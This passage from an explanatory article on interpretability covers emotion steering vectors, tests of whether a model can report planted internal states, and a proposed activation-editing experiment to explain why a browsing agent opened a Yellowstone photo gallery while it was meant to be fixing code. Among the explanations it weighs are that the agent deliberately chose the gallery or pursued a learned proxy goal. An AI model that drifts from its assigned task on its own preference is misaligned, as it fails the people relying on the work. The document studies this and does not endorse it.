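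Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 77% of them with "blissful" steering and about 15% with "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that correlated most strongly with preference also tended to have the largest effects. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies the model feels anything.

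Their results also complicate the idea that Claude grew bored over a long coding session. The vectors tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current piece of text. The researchers found no evidence of a lasting mood in the model's activity, although the model can keep track of an emotion indirectly by looking back at earlier text. Boredom that built up over an hour would have to influence each click through the record of the session.

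### Testing whether a model can report its own states

Experimenters can also use steering to test introspection, because they know what they changed inside the model. For example, they could add a direction for mountain scenery while an agent writes code, then ask the agent whether anything unrelated to the code is influencing it. In control runs, they would add nothing or a random direction of the same size.

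If the agent mentions scenery much more often with the scenery direction than without it, its reports carry some information about the planted state. However, the agent must answer before the steering affects anything it can read. If it has already written a comment about mountains in the code, it could infer the influence from that comment, as an outside observer would.

Even a good result would apply only to the kind of state the experimenter planted. An agent might detect a strong, artificial thought of mountains but have no access to the process that made a bright thumbnail attractive. Asking an agent about its choice also starts a new computation, as it did when GPT-OSS-20B answered questions about walls it had just walked into, so the answer may not describe the original decision.

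### An experiment that could decide a detour case

The behavioural tests imagined an agent that opens a gallery of Yellowstone photographs in 30% of runs while it should be fixing a program. If its weights are open, researchers could combine those tests with the methods above:

1. Find a representation of the task by comparing activations on the same page under different instructions.
2. Find a representation of the link's prominence by restyling the link and leaving its wording alone.
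3. Find a representation of the expected result by telling the agent in some runs that the gallery is full and in others that it is empty.
4. Suppress each representation in turn, with random edits of the same size as a control, and count the detours.

| Explanation | Task suppressed | Prominence suppressed | Expected photographs suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Execution error | More errors of every kind | Same | Same |
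| Capture by a salient element | More detours | Fewer | Same |
| Learned proxy goal | Same or more | Fewer if the goal is visual | Fewer if the agent acts on expected results |
| Imitation | Fewer if the character needs work to take a break from | Similar | Probably fewer |
| Information search | Fewer | Same | Fewer |
| Deliberate choice | More | Depends on what the agent values | Fewer |

Suppressing the task's influence on the agent would distinguish information search from deliberate choice. An agent looking for a picture to use in its program would no longer have a reason to fetch one, whereas one weighing the gallery against the program would have less reason to stay with the program.

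To test whether the model compares the two options, the researchers could lower the internal value of the code editor and leave the gallery's unchanged. Detours should become more common if the click depends on both options, but not if the thumbnail triggers it alone. Lowering a value is better than raising one because Gilg and colleagues found that raising the value of an already attractive task had little effect. Two competing automatic responses could also produce this increase, so it would support deliberation only if the expected photographs mattered too.

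Each edit needs its own check. Suppressing prominence should weaken the effect of an orange background when the agent chooses a hotel. After suppressing the expected photographs, the researchers should ask the agent to find the gallery. If it can't, the edit has stopped it recognising the gallery, as subtracting the cheese vector seems to have done with the cheese in the maze.

An experiment would need about 60 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in detours from 30% to 10% of runs, and about 290 to detect a fall from 30% to 20%. If the agent took detours in only 1% of runs, the experiment would need nearly 800 per condition to detect even their elimination.

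### Obstacles

The companies behind the best-known browsing agents do not release their weights, so outsiders can't read or edit the activations. Anthropic can study its own models, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To explain the Yellowstone episode, it would also need the screenshots and text the model received, because the activations depend on the whole input. Outside researchers could study an open agent such as UI-TARS, which might show how a detour can arise. That wouldn't establish what caused Claude's, since even maze agents with identical training ended up preferring different colours.

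Long runs produce a lot of data. GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 activations per token at each layer. At that width, 100 screenshots of 1,500 tokens each would produce 432 million numbers at a single layer. Researchers would also have to know which tokens to examine, because the preference behind a click can settle hundreds of tokens before it appears in the text. In a browsing session, the relevant moment might be several pages earlier.

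The model's features may not match the concepts in the table either. In one set of maze agents, an apparent preference for yellow depended partly on the red and green channels of the image. "Prominence" could similarly be a mixture of contrast, position and a learned expectation about buttons, each represented in a different place in the model. Suppressing one of these might leave the detour rate unchanged because the others compensate, as the remaining cheese-tracking parts of the maze network may have done.

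A failed edit is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one. If the detour rate stays at 30% after researchers suppress the representation of the expected photographs, the photographs may not influence the agent's choice, or the edit may have missed some of the places where the network represents them. Replacing the activations at every layer with those from a page without the gallery would be more thorough, but it would also hide the thumbnail, so researchers could no longer separate the effect of the photographs from that of the link.
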